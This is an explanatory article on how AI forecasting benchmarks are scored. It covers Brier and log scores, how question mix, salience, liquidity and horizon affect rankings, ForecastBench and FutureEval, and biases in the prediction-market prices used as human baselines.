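# Scoring AI forecasters when accuracy depends on question salience and time horizon

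## What forecasting benchmarks measure and why the mix of questions matters

A forecasting benchmark tests how well AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs), predict future events. The organizers collect questions, get a probability from each system, and score the probabilities once the answers are known. Most also compare the systems with humans, either by asking people the same questions or by recording prediction market prices. The advantage over an ordinary exam is that the answers cannot leak into a model's training data, because they do not exist yet when the model is tested.

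The blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other types of question. A single average score is a poor measure of that decline because it depends on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the questions in the set are.

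### Questions, answers and prices

A binary forecasting question has two possible answers, yes and no. A usable one also names a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. An example is "Will the US Centers for Disease Control report at least 10,000 human cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before January 1, 2026?" After the deadline, someone checks the count and the question resolves to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Once a question is resolved, anyone can score the forecasts. Platforms sometimes annul a question because its wording proved ambiguous, and annulled questions are not scored.

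Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the answer. A "yes" contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 36 cents, a trader who believes the event has a 50% chance can expect to make 14 cents by buying it. Enough such purchases push the price up. The price settles roughly where traders no longer see a profit, which is why people read a price of 36 cents as a 36% probability.

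A market price only approximately reflects the probability of an outcome. A market with few traders can sit at an old price for weeks, and even busy markets often show a favorite-longshot bias, meaning that prices overstate the probability of unlikely outcomes and understate that of likely ones. Some platforms, such as Metaculus, have no contracts and instead combine probabilities submitted by users into a community forecast. Benchmark designers often call questions from both kinds of platform "market questions", which hides this difference.

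### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast. Some papers, such as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so it helps to check which version a paper uses before comparing its scores with others.

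The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It differs most from the Brier score when a forecast is extreme and wrong. If a forecaster gives 0.99 to an event that fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. If the forecast is 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that a forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite log score. Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that most winners of its bot tournaments, where scoring builds on the log score, set a minimum and a maximum for their predictions, and these large penalties may be part of the reason.

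Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier's 1950 paper as the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error |p − y| of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has the lower expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.30. The percentage of correct yes/no calls is proper, but it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

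The algebra for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the event's true probability, which one can read as the best probability anyone could give from what is knowable on the forecast date. The event happens with probability q, and the score is then (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². So the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only p. The squared term (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero only at p = q, so reporting honestly is the only optimal strategy.

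### The question's part and the forecaster's part

The same formula splits an average Brier score into two parts. The term q(1 − q) depends only on the question, so no forecaster can reduce it. It is largest for a coin flip (0.25) and small for a near-certainty (0.0475 when q is 0.05). The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which measures how far the forecast was from the true probability.

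The question's part is often much larger than the forecaster's. A perfect forecaster who is asked only about coin flips scores 0.25. A careless one who says 0.30 for events with a true probability of 0.05 scores 0.0475 + 0.0625 = 0.11, and looks more than twice as good. A program can also score well without reading the questions if most of the answers are "no". If one event in ten happens, a program that prints 0.10 for every question scores 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore warns that one can't tell from a low score alone how much a model learns from reading each question.

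We cannot simply subtract q(1 − q), because nobody observes q. A resolved question gives only a single 0 or 1, so q has to be estimated from another source, such as a market price or a panel of experts. This estimate is called a reference forecast, and its errors affect the comparison.

The log score splits in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form, in which the expected value of any proper score is an entropy, which depends only on the question, plus a divergence between the forecast and the truth. The choice of score still matters because the divergences differ, so two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained the same model five times on the same questions, each time rewarding it with a different proper score. The model trained on the Brier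 score had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from events that did not (discrimination). The model trained on the log score had the best log score and the best calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies.

### How the mix reverses a ranking

Because so much of a score depends on the question, a better forecaster can rank below a worse one when they answer different questions. For example, forecaster A could beat forecaster B by 0.01 on both easy and hard questions but still rank lower because A answers mostly hard questions and B mostly easy ones.

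| | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Easy answered | Hard answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.19 | 20 | 80 | 0.162 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 80 | 20 | 0.088 |

A's average is (20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.19) / 100 = 0.162, and B's is (80 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.088. B seems nearly twice as accurate, even though it is worse on both groups of questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

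A much smaller imbalance is enough to reverse the ranking. Each forecaster scores 0.14 worse on hard questions than on easy ones, and A scores 0.01 better than B on questions of equal difficulty. A therefore falls behind B once A's share of hard questions exceeds B's by more than 0.01 / 0.14, or about 7 percentage points. For example, if 54 of A's 100 questions are hard and 46 of B's 100 are, A averages 0.1256 and trails B, which averages 0.1244.

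A difficulty gap of 0.14 is realistic. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested several LLMs on 150 questions from prediction platforms, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5 scored 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports. By comparison, the gap between the best LLM and the best human group on ForecastBench in October 2025 was 0.02.

Giving every forecaster the same questions solves the problem in the table, because q(1 − q) is then identical for both sides and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The mix still matters because the choice of topics can change which model ranks higher. In Karkar and Chopra's results, GPT-5 is slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet over all six topics, at 0.228 against 0.235, but Claude is ahead on geopolitics and entertainment alone, at 0.175 against 0.19. Both rankings are correct for the topics they cover.

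These numbers may be unreliable, though. Gaps this small on 25 questions per topic are well within chance. GPT-4.1's results are also inconsistent, because it got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its yes/no answers had matched its probabilities, the worst possible score would have been 0.34 (12% of answers completely wrong, the rest right at 50% confidence). The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, so the model probably sometimes reported its confidence in "no" and the scoring treated it as the probability of "yes". The GPT-5 and Claude scores contain no such contradiction, but they come from the same prompt and could contain the same error.

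### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Software generates the other half from data series, such as counts of riots, economic indicators, stock prices and sports records on Wikipedia. One generated question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. FRI compares AI forecasts with those of members of the public and superforecasters, people with a long record of top results in forecasting tournaments. It scores market questions and data-series questions separately, then averages the two scores.

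That averaging is itself a choice about how to weight the mix of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data-series questions for the superforecasters, so each of their market questions weighs about nine times as much as each data-series question. The market questions are also mostly easy. About half have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and if those prices are right, a perfect forecaster can expect to score below 0.05 on average on that half.

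The AI systems and the superforecasters also answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several AI systems that are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but FRI last collected superforecaster predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is therefore partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI lists the same weakness among its own caveats. To compare scores across the two sets of questions, FRI uses a difficulty adjustment, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was.

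Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of the raw score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. They first described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake after a reader pointed out that for a single question the index reduces to the absolute error, which is not strictly proper. The leaderboard order is the same under both scales.

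A change in the mix of questions has also changed the index. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the way FRI's software converts adjusted scores into the index. The software first adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each forecaster's adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%.

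### FutureEval

FutureEval belongs to the forecasting platform Metaculus and has two main parts. For the model leaderboard, Metaculus runs the major LLMs with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions. In the tournaments, outside developers enter their own forecasting bots to compete for prize money over a season of about four months. The questions are yes/no, multiple choice or numeric, and Metaculus's writers largely avoid the entertainment topics that fill prediction markets. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") answered 99 of them.

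The comparison between Pros and bots uses only the questions that both sides answered, which leaves a small sample. The score is essentially a difference between log scores, so any part that depends only on the question cancels. For the most recent season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the Pros ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

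### Obscure questions, thin markets and unequal horizons

Even a benchmark with a sound score and a shared set of questions runs into three difficulties.

Salience, the amount of public attention a question gets, varies widely on open platforms. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions, many of which concerned a daily coin flip or whether a particular user would receive a donation. They removed the markets with little trading and then filtered by topic, which left 392 questions. Filtering like this is hard to avoid, but it leaves well-known questions, and a model's score on those may be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions that hardly anyone has written about.

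In markets with low liquidity, small trades can move the price, so one person with a modest sum can set it. A benchmark designer who uses that price as the reference forecast may credit an AI with beating the market when the AI has only beaten one careless trader. The price is also a poor measure of how hard the question was.

Questions also differ in horizon, the time between a forecast and the date on which the answer becomes known. In the original ForecastBench design, the same data-series question had horizons from 7 days to 10 years. Difficulty changes with the horizon, and how it changes depends on the subject. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), where the questions concern a simulated world, technologies were fairly predictable, while the size of a treasury or the number of cities was more exposed to disruption. Short-horizon questions also resolve first, so a model that joined a leaderboard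 two months ago is scored only on those, while older entries are also scored on some long-horizon forecasts.

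## Selecting questions and recording their salience and liquidity

Organizers can sort questions by salience and liquidity only if they recorded both on the day of the forecast. A market's order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, empties when the market closes. The market's total volume keeps growing until then, so a figure looked up a month later overstates how much had been traded when the forecasters made their predictions.

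### What to record for each question

| Record | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, in total and over the past week | How much money has changed hands | The total grows with the market's age, and platforms count it differently |
| Open interest | The value of contracts that traders still hold | It stays high after the holders stop paying attention |
| Bid-ask spread and depth | The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, and how much a trader can buy before the price moves | Both need a live order book |
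| Number of traders or forecasters | How many people stand behind the price | A few large accounts may do most of the trading |
| News coverage | Attention outside the platform | The count depends on the search terms |
| Topic | The subject of the question | Platforms label topics differently |
| Price, with the time | The market's probability at one moment | An old trade can look like a current price |

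Volume and open interest differ because traders can resell the same contract many times. If Ann buys a new contract and sells it to Ben the next day, volume is two contracts and open interest is one.

Designers filter on volume more than on anything else, but their thresholds are hard to compare. Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* tests on markets with at least $1,000 of volume. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) required 5,000 contracts, which cost $4,750 at 95 cents each but $100 at 2 cents each. Manifold uses play money and Metaculus has no trades at all, so no single cutoff works everywhere. Ranking questions within each platform avoids this problem.

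Trading volume depends on how it is counted, even on one platform. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects every trade on the first version of Polymarket's exchange, from November 2022 to April 2026. The trades total $60.9 billion, or $28.6 billion after removing records that came from Polymarket's own routing addresses. The top 1% of accounts that accept standing offers made 70% of the volume on that side, which is a good reason to record the number of traders as well.

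Trading and public interest differ most clearly in sports. Qin and Yang count about a million ordinary yes/no markets, excluding linked sets such as one market per presidential candidate. About 484,000 of them concern sports, 301,000 are on whether some price will go up or down over a period that can be as short as a minute, and 161,000 concern crypto. Politics has 21,700 and science and technology about 4,000. A random sample of 500 would contain about eleven questions on politics and two on science and technology. A tennis match can attract heavy trading for an afternoon and be forgotten within a week, while a court case that will change an industry may have hardly any traders. The match would rank higher by volume, although the court case would probably get more news coverage.

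A count of news articles over a fixed period measures salience better than a yes/no flag for coverage, provided that the organizers check what the search returns. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) retrieved Google News material for 92% of 38,666 Polymarket markets, so a flag would barely distinguish them. Karkar and Chopra searched for news on the question "Will MATS applications open in March?", which concerned an academic program. Most of the results were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so an article count would have overstated the question's coverage. A model that had correctly answered "yes" without news switched to "no" when given these results.

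### Whether to drop thin markets

Markets on open platforms are usually thinly traded. In the Polymarket data behind *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI trading strategies, 35% of markets had a single trade and the median market had four. Cheng and colleagues captured an order book for only 49% of their markets, partly because 11,882 of the markets had already closed. After they also required news and a known answer, 5,097 markets remained, 13% of the total.

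Karkar and Chopra started with 10,000 questions covering January to July 2025 and cut them to 392. They first dropped thinly traded markets, but they don't give a volume cutoff in their description of the method. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the remaining questions into six topics and rejected any that fit none, which left about 700. Some of these were still about private matters, such as whether a certain user would be active on Manifold again before April, and a second pass with a stricter prompt removed them. The results below give the percentage of yes/no questions the models answered correctly without access to news.

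| Topic | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| Technology | 68 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Politics | 64 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Entertainment | 52 | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| Sports | 52 | 48 | 48 | 60 |
| Finance | 56 | 44 | 48 | 40 |

With only 25 questions per topic, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The gap between geopolitics and finance is too large to be due to chance, but most of the other gaps could be. The geopolitics figures don't prove much skill, because most of those questions may have resolved to "no". Adding news helped on some topics and hurt on others. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment.

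The main drawback of a volume filter is that it removes obscure questions, which have no human forecast for a model to copy. On a famous question, a model that can search the web may find and repeat a market price, a bookmaker's odds or a pundit's estimate. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets to prevent this. They also found that giving the market price to an LLM without search improved its Brier score on ForecastBench's market questions from 0.116 to 0.103. A benchmark made up of well-known questions therefore makes it hard to tell whether a model reasoned well or copied a good forecast. It also provides little evidence of accuracy on questions that no crowd has forecast, which are the ones where people most need an AI forecast.

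A filter on trading volume removes jokes and markets whose creator controls the outcome, badly worded questions, and serious questions that few people trade. Only the last kind is worth keeping, and an LLM judge or a human editor can identify the others from their text. So it seems better to screen the text first and use volume only to group the questions that remain. Prices in the low-volume group are too noisy to serve as a strong reference forecast, but organizers can still score forecasts on those questions against the outcomes and compare AI systems with one another.

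### How accuracy changes with volume and liquidity

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports results by volume for 3,000 questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Four Claude models and two Qwen models saw only the text of each question, with no search and no price. About half of the questions resolved after June 2025. On those, a program that always forecast the overall share of "yes" answers would score 0.216. The Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger Qwen model, at 0.210, was indistinguishable from the program, and the smaller one was worse, at 0.234. The comparison slightly favors the program, because nobody knows the share of "yes" answers in advance.

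Topic affected scores more than model version did. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the largest difference in the paper's paired comparisons of Claude models was 0.009. But Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics questions, its worst result on any topic with at least 20 questions. Scores on groups this small vary too much to show which topics suit LLMs.

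To study salience, the researchers split the questions into thirds by trading volume. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models scored 0.195 to 0.208 on the least traded third, 0.168 to 0.182 on the middle third and 0.209 to 0.220 on the most traded third. The researchers focus on the outer thirds, where the most traded questions were harder than the least traded ones after June 2025 but slightly easier before 2025. They attribute the reversal to models having memorized prominent events from their training data. That is plausible, and it would mean that tests on past events overstate models' accuracy most on famous questions. However, the later gaps between the outer thirds are only 0.005 to 0.019, and with about 500 questions in each third, chance alone can produce a gap of about 0.025. The gap between the middle and top thirds is larger than 0.025, and the researchers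 don't explain it. Without a base rate for each third, one can't tell whether the models forecast the top third less skillfully or its questions were simply closer to coin flips.

Another weakness of the memory test is that the researchers separated seen from unseen questions at the earliest training cutoff among the Claude models, although only the latest cutoff guarantees that none of the models has seen the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has training data up to January 2026, so about 480 of its 1,152 supposedly unseen questions resolved before its cutoff.

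*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared LLM forecasts with market prices. Six LLMs received news summaries and made daily forecasts on 53 Polymarket markets in the summer of 2025, producing 14,099 pairs of forecasts and market prices. Every market had at least $1,000 of liquidity. Halldórsson split the markets into thirds by volume and compared the first, middle and last forecasts for each one. In the low-volume third, the LLMs' median Brier score was worse than the market's by 0.0029 to 0.0052, depending on the forecast stage. In the other two thirds, the gap was typically above 0.07. The market scored better at every stage and volume level, and the stage made little difference.

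Near-certain questions could explain why the gap between LLMs and the market price is small in thin markets. Suppose the market gives an event a 2% chance, a model gives it 7%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0049 − 0.0004 = 0.0045, which is inside Halldórsson's range for thin markets. If the low-volume third contained many such questions, its small gap would have little to do with liquidity. Each third also has only about 18 markets. Several of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, were weak even by 2025 standards, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to current systems.

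Halldórsson sorted the markets by their final volume, which includes trades made after the forecasts. Surprising developments attract traders, so questions with a surprise tend to end up in the high-volume group, and forecasters get those questions wrong. Scores in that group would look poor even if attention had no effect on skill. A comparison with the market price is partly protected, because the same surprise also hurts the market's score. The raw scores in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* are more vulnerable to this bias, since its sample comes from closed markets and its volumes are probably final totals too.

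The AIA Forecaster, a stronger system from the investment firm Bridgewater, also did worse against liquid markets. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, it scored 0.0753 against the market's 0.0965. The market price was one of its inputs, but it also beat the market without the price, scoring 0.085. Alur and colleagues then built a harder set of 322 questions, each asked on five dates, from markets that had been open for at least a week and met the 5,000-contract threshold. They kept politics, economics and technology and left out sports and weather. On this set, the system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. The two sets differ in topic and period as well as liquidity, so liquidity may explain only part of the change.

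PolyBench tested whether seven LLMs could make money betting on markets in February 2026. The models saw each market's order book and recent news and could either bet or skip. With bets of up to $10, MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash earned 6.2%, while the other five lost money. As the maximum bet rose to $1,000, the two winners' returns shrank because larger orders used up the best offers. An apparent advantage over a thin market may therefore be worth only a few dollars. Cheng and colleagues rejected the Brier score, arguing that these markets offer no reliable reference probability, but the score needs only the outcome. Their own measure ignores skipped markets, so each model is scored on a different, self-chosen set of questions.

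Qin and Yang found that less liquid markets had more accurate prices, contrary to the usual view of liquidity. Across 1,019 resolved markets, a one-cent wider spread was associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower. They suggest that high trading costs keep casual traders out and leave niche markets to specialists. Another possible explanation is near-certain questions, which have low Brier scores whatever the spread. The regression includes the average price only as a linear effect, so it can't capture that questions priced near 0 and near 1 are both easy. Until someone separates the two explanations, a wide spread is weak evidence that a price is wrong.

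### Near-certain questions

About half of ForecastBench's market questions are near-certain, which shrinks the average difference between forecasters. If one forecaster scores 0.03 better on the other questions and the two are equal on the near-certain ones, the overall difference is only 0.015.

Dominus sorted 423,396 resolved ForecastBench forecasts by how far the market price was from 0.5. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 0.5. Its performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the groups closest to and farthest from 0.5, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013. A benchmark's share of near-certain questions therefore affects how well AI systems seem to do against the market.

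The Brier score is also barely sensitive to skill on rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1%, the expected penalty for forecasting 4% instead of 1% is 0.0009. The expected penalty for forecasting 60% on a coin flip is 0.01, eleven times as much. Under the log score, the two penalties are nearly equal, at 0.017 and 0.020. A designer who wants to test forecasts of rare events needs a separate group for those questions and should report the log score alongside the Brier score.

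Some near-certain questions can be dropped because their outcome is already known and the market has not yet closed. Most Polymarket questions are priced very close to 0 or 1, often for this reason, so Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, kept only markets priced between 0.05 and 0.95. But a price filter can also remove real forecasting questions, such as whether a large bank will fail this month. Someone has to read the questions to tell the two kinds apart.

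### Automatically generated questions

Organizers can also write questions that no platform has listed, and LLMs can now do most of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the company FutureSearch that starts from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles from around the world, plus revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies. An LLM agent with web access drafts up to seven questions from each text, and another adds a precise rule for settling the answer. Separate agents then check whether each question is worth asking, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts remained. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the remaining questions, accepting about three quarters, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejecting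 8% as flawed.

Three copies of the same kind of agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, looked up each outcome, and one based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. A human expert then checked 100 questions and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. The researchers therefore estimate that the answers are about 95% accurate, with a plausible range of roughly 90% to 98%. They estimate that about 4% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set by hand would take about 325 hours.

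Even a few wrongly recorded answers matter, and they hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose the system records "yes" for 2% of the questions when the truth is "no". A forecaster that correctly said 5% on those questions scores 0.9025 on each instead of 0.0025, which worsens its average by 0.018. A forecaster that said 30% has its average worsened by only 0.008. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a gap of 0.015. The real errors went in both directions, and there were too few to say how they affected this ranking. Organizers could reduce the effect of such errors by having a person check the questions where a confident forecast turned out badly wrong, as long as they do this for every system.

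Generated questions can cover prominent topics even though they have no market price for a model to copy. Most of the source texts were news articles, so 8% of the questions concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 4% concern Iran's nuclear program. A model can find plenty of expert opinion on both. Generated questions always have zero trading volume, so news coverage is the only available measure of their salience. To get obscure questions, the designer would have to start from obscure texts, such as local newspapers or minor court filings, but the answers to those questions are harder to settle automatically.

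## Biases in the market prices used as human baselines

Market prices are the usual human baseline for automated benchmarks because they exist for thousands of questions and are free to collect. They also contain systematic errors, and an AI system can score better than the market by correcting them, even without any information about the events. The best-known of these errors is the favorite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. For example, contracts priced at 4 cents might pay out 2.5% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents might pay out 85% of the time.

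### Measuring the bias

The simplest way to measure the bias is to group contracts by price and compare each group's average price with the share that paid out. Suppose 1,000 contracts traded at 4 cents and 25 of them paid $1. Buyers spent $40 and got back $25, so they lost 37.5%. If the true payout rate is 2.5%, the gap from 4% reaches two standard errors only after about 430 independent questions at that price. ForecastBench's superforecaster comparison has 57 resolved market questions across all prices, so benchmark designers have to learn about the bias from studies of whole exchanges.

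Another method fits a curve to all prices at once:

logit(q) = a + b · logit(p)

Calibration can be modeled as logit(q) = a + b·logit(p), where p is the price, q is how often contracts at that price pay out, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Prices are calibrated if a = 0 and b = 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 0.5. With a = 0 and b = 1.25, contracts priced at 0.80 pay out 85% of the time, and those priced at 0.04 pay out 1.8% of the time. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.75, contracts priced at 0.80 pay out only 74% of the time. The intercept a represents a tilt toward "yes" or "no" at every price. Because the model has only one slope, it can't describe a market in which only the favorites are mispriced.

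Economists often report returns instead. A contract bought at p and kept until the question resolves returns (y − p)/p, where y is 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the price magnifies errors on cheap contracts. An error of 1.5 percentage points is 37.5% of a 4-cent price but less than 2% of an 80-cent price.

### Where the bias comes from

Richard Griffith first described the favorite-longshot bias in 1949, in American horse racing. Mukhtar Ali found it again in 1977 in more than 20,000 races, and a 1988 review by Richard Thaler and William Ziemba suggested that betting on extreme favorites could be profitable. Snowberg and Wolfers's *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010) used data on all 6.4 million US horse starts from 1992 to 2001. Bettors lost 61% on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer, 23% on horses picked at random and 5.5% on the favorite in every race. Betting on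 extreme favorites was not profitable. The bias also appeared in Australia and Britain, but earlier studies of Hong Kong races did not find it.

The cause of the bias matters to a benchmark designer because different explanations predict bias in different prices. Bettors may know the odds but enjoy risk, and so accept poor returns for a small chance of a big win, or they may overestimate small probabilities. Either explanation can fit the prices of simple bets on the winner perfectly, so Snowberg and Wolfers turned to bets on combinations, such as the exacta, which names the first two horses in order. An exacta is almost always a long shot, so it should be badly overpriced if bettors pay extra for risk. If they instead misjudge one horse at a time, an exacta on two horses with middling odds should be only slightly overpriced. The misperception model came closer to the actual price for 58%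 of exactas and for 71% of trifectas, which name the first three horses. The test can't rule out every kind of misperception, because bettors who misjudged the chance of the whole combination in one step would produce the same prices as risk lovers.

Neither risk-loving traders nor misperceived probabilities explain the favorite-longshot bias on Polymarket well. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. If a group of risk lovers sustained the bias, habitual longshot buyers should bear more than their share of the losses. The 10% of accounts that had favored longshots most in the past made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases, but they lost 22% on them, about the same as everyone else (20%). If misperception caused the bias, the largest distortions should be near 0 and 1, but the largest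 errors in probability were at middle prices, and sports markets showed no favorite-longshot bias.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) explain the bias by the balance of information and noise. They model pool betting, where winners share all the money staked and a horse's share of the bets acts as its price. Everyone bets at the last moment, using a private tip. Suppose there are two horses and each bettor picks the winner two thirds of the time. If one horse gets exactly one more bet than the other, its chance of winning is 67% however many people bet, because the other bets cancel out. But its share of the money is 100% with one bettor, 67% with three, 60% with five and 50.5% with 101. The price is too extreme in a tiny pool and too close to 50% in a large one. The bias should therefore grow with the number of informed bettors and reverse when noise dominates, as it does in lotteries.

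The mechanism depends on bettors being unable to react to the final odds. Le (2026) argues in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that explanations based on pooled odds don't apply to Kalshi and Polymarket, because traders there see the price and can bet against it.

Costs can also keep a wrong price in place. Suppose a contract at 4 cents has a true probability of 2.5%. A trader who buys "no" at 96 cents receives 97.5 cents on average, a gain of 1.6%. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, give Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer as 7 cents × p × (1 − p) per contract, which cuts the gain to about 1.3%. If the question resolves in a year, a savings account may pay more, and traders would then have little reason to correct the price. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen made this argument in 2013 about the InTrade exchange, where they found the bias in contracts far from closing but no significant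 bias near closing.

The fee also takes a larger share of the price of cheap contracts, 6.7% at 5 cents compared with 0.35% at 95 cents. However, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots in Polymarket markets with no reported fee. These losses were no smaller in events where traders needed less cash to bet against longshots. The study compared different events rather than the same events before and after a change, so costs could still contribute to the losses.

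Even an unbiased price need not equal what traders believe on average. Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model in which every trader stakes the same budget on whichever side looks underpriced. If a "yes" contract is priced at p, a dollar buys 1/p "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − p) "no" contracts. The numbers bought on each side must match, so a fraction p of the traders must buy "yes". Those traders put the probability above p, and the rest put it below. The average belief is lowest when the "yes" buyers are barely above p and everyone else is at 0, which gives p × p = p². It is highest when the "yes" buyers are certain and everyone else is just under p, which gives p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p². At a price of 0.60, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84. Under some other assumptions about how much people bet, the price does equal the average belief. So a system that beats the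 market price has not necessarily beaten the average opinion of the traders.

### Makers and takers on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of volume and open for at least a day. They recorded the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before that. Counting both sides of each contract, about a third of the prices were 10 cents or less and another third were 90 cents or more.

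Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Buyers above 50 cents made small gains. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the profit on "yes" contracts, in cents:

profit = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

On this line, a 5-cent contract pays out about 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent contract about 96.5%.

The average return before fees was −20%, even though every cent one trader loses goes to another. This is possible because the average gives every contract equal weight, whatever its price. For example, if a 5-cent "yes" has a true probability of 3%, its buyer loses 40% on average and the buyer of the 95-cent "no" gains 2.1%, so the average of the two returns is −19%.

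Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers 9.6%, and both did worst on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about each event and choose which role to play. With disagreement alone, the model wrongly predicted that makers would profit most on cheap contracts. It fitted the data only when they shifted traders' average belief 6% to 12% of the way from the truth toward 50%. With a 9% shift, traders would on average put an event with a true probability of 15% at about 18%. A small misperception of probabilities therefore seems to contribute to the poor returns on cheap Kalshi contracts.

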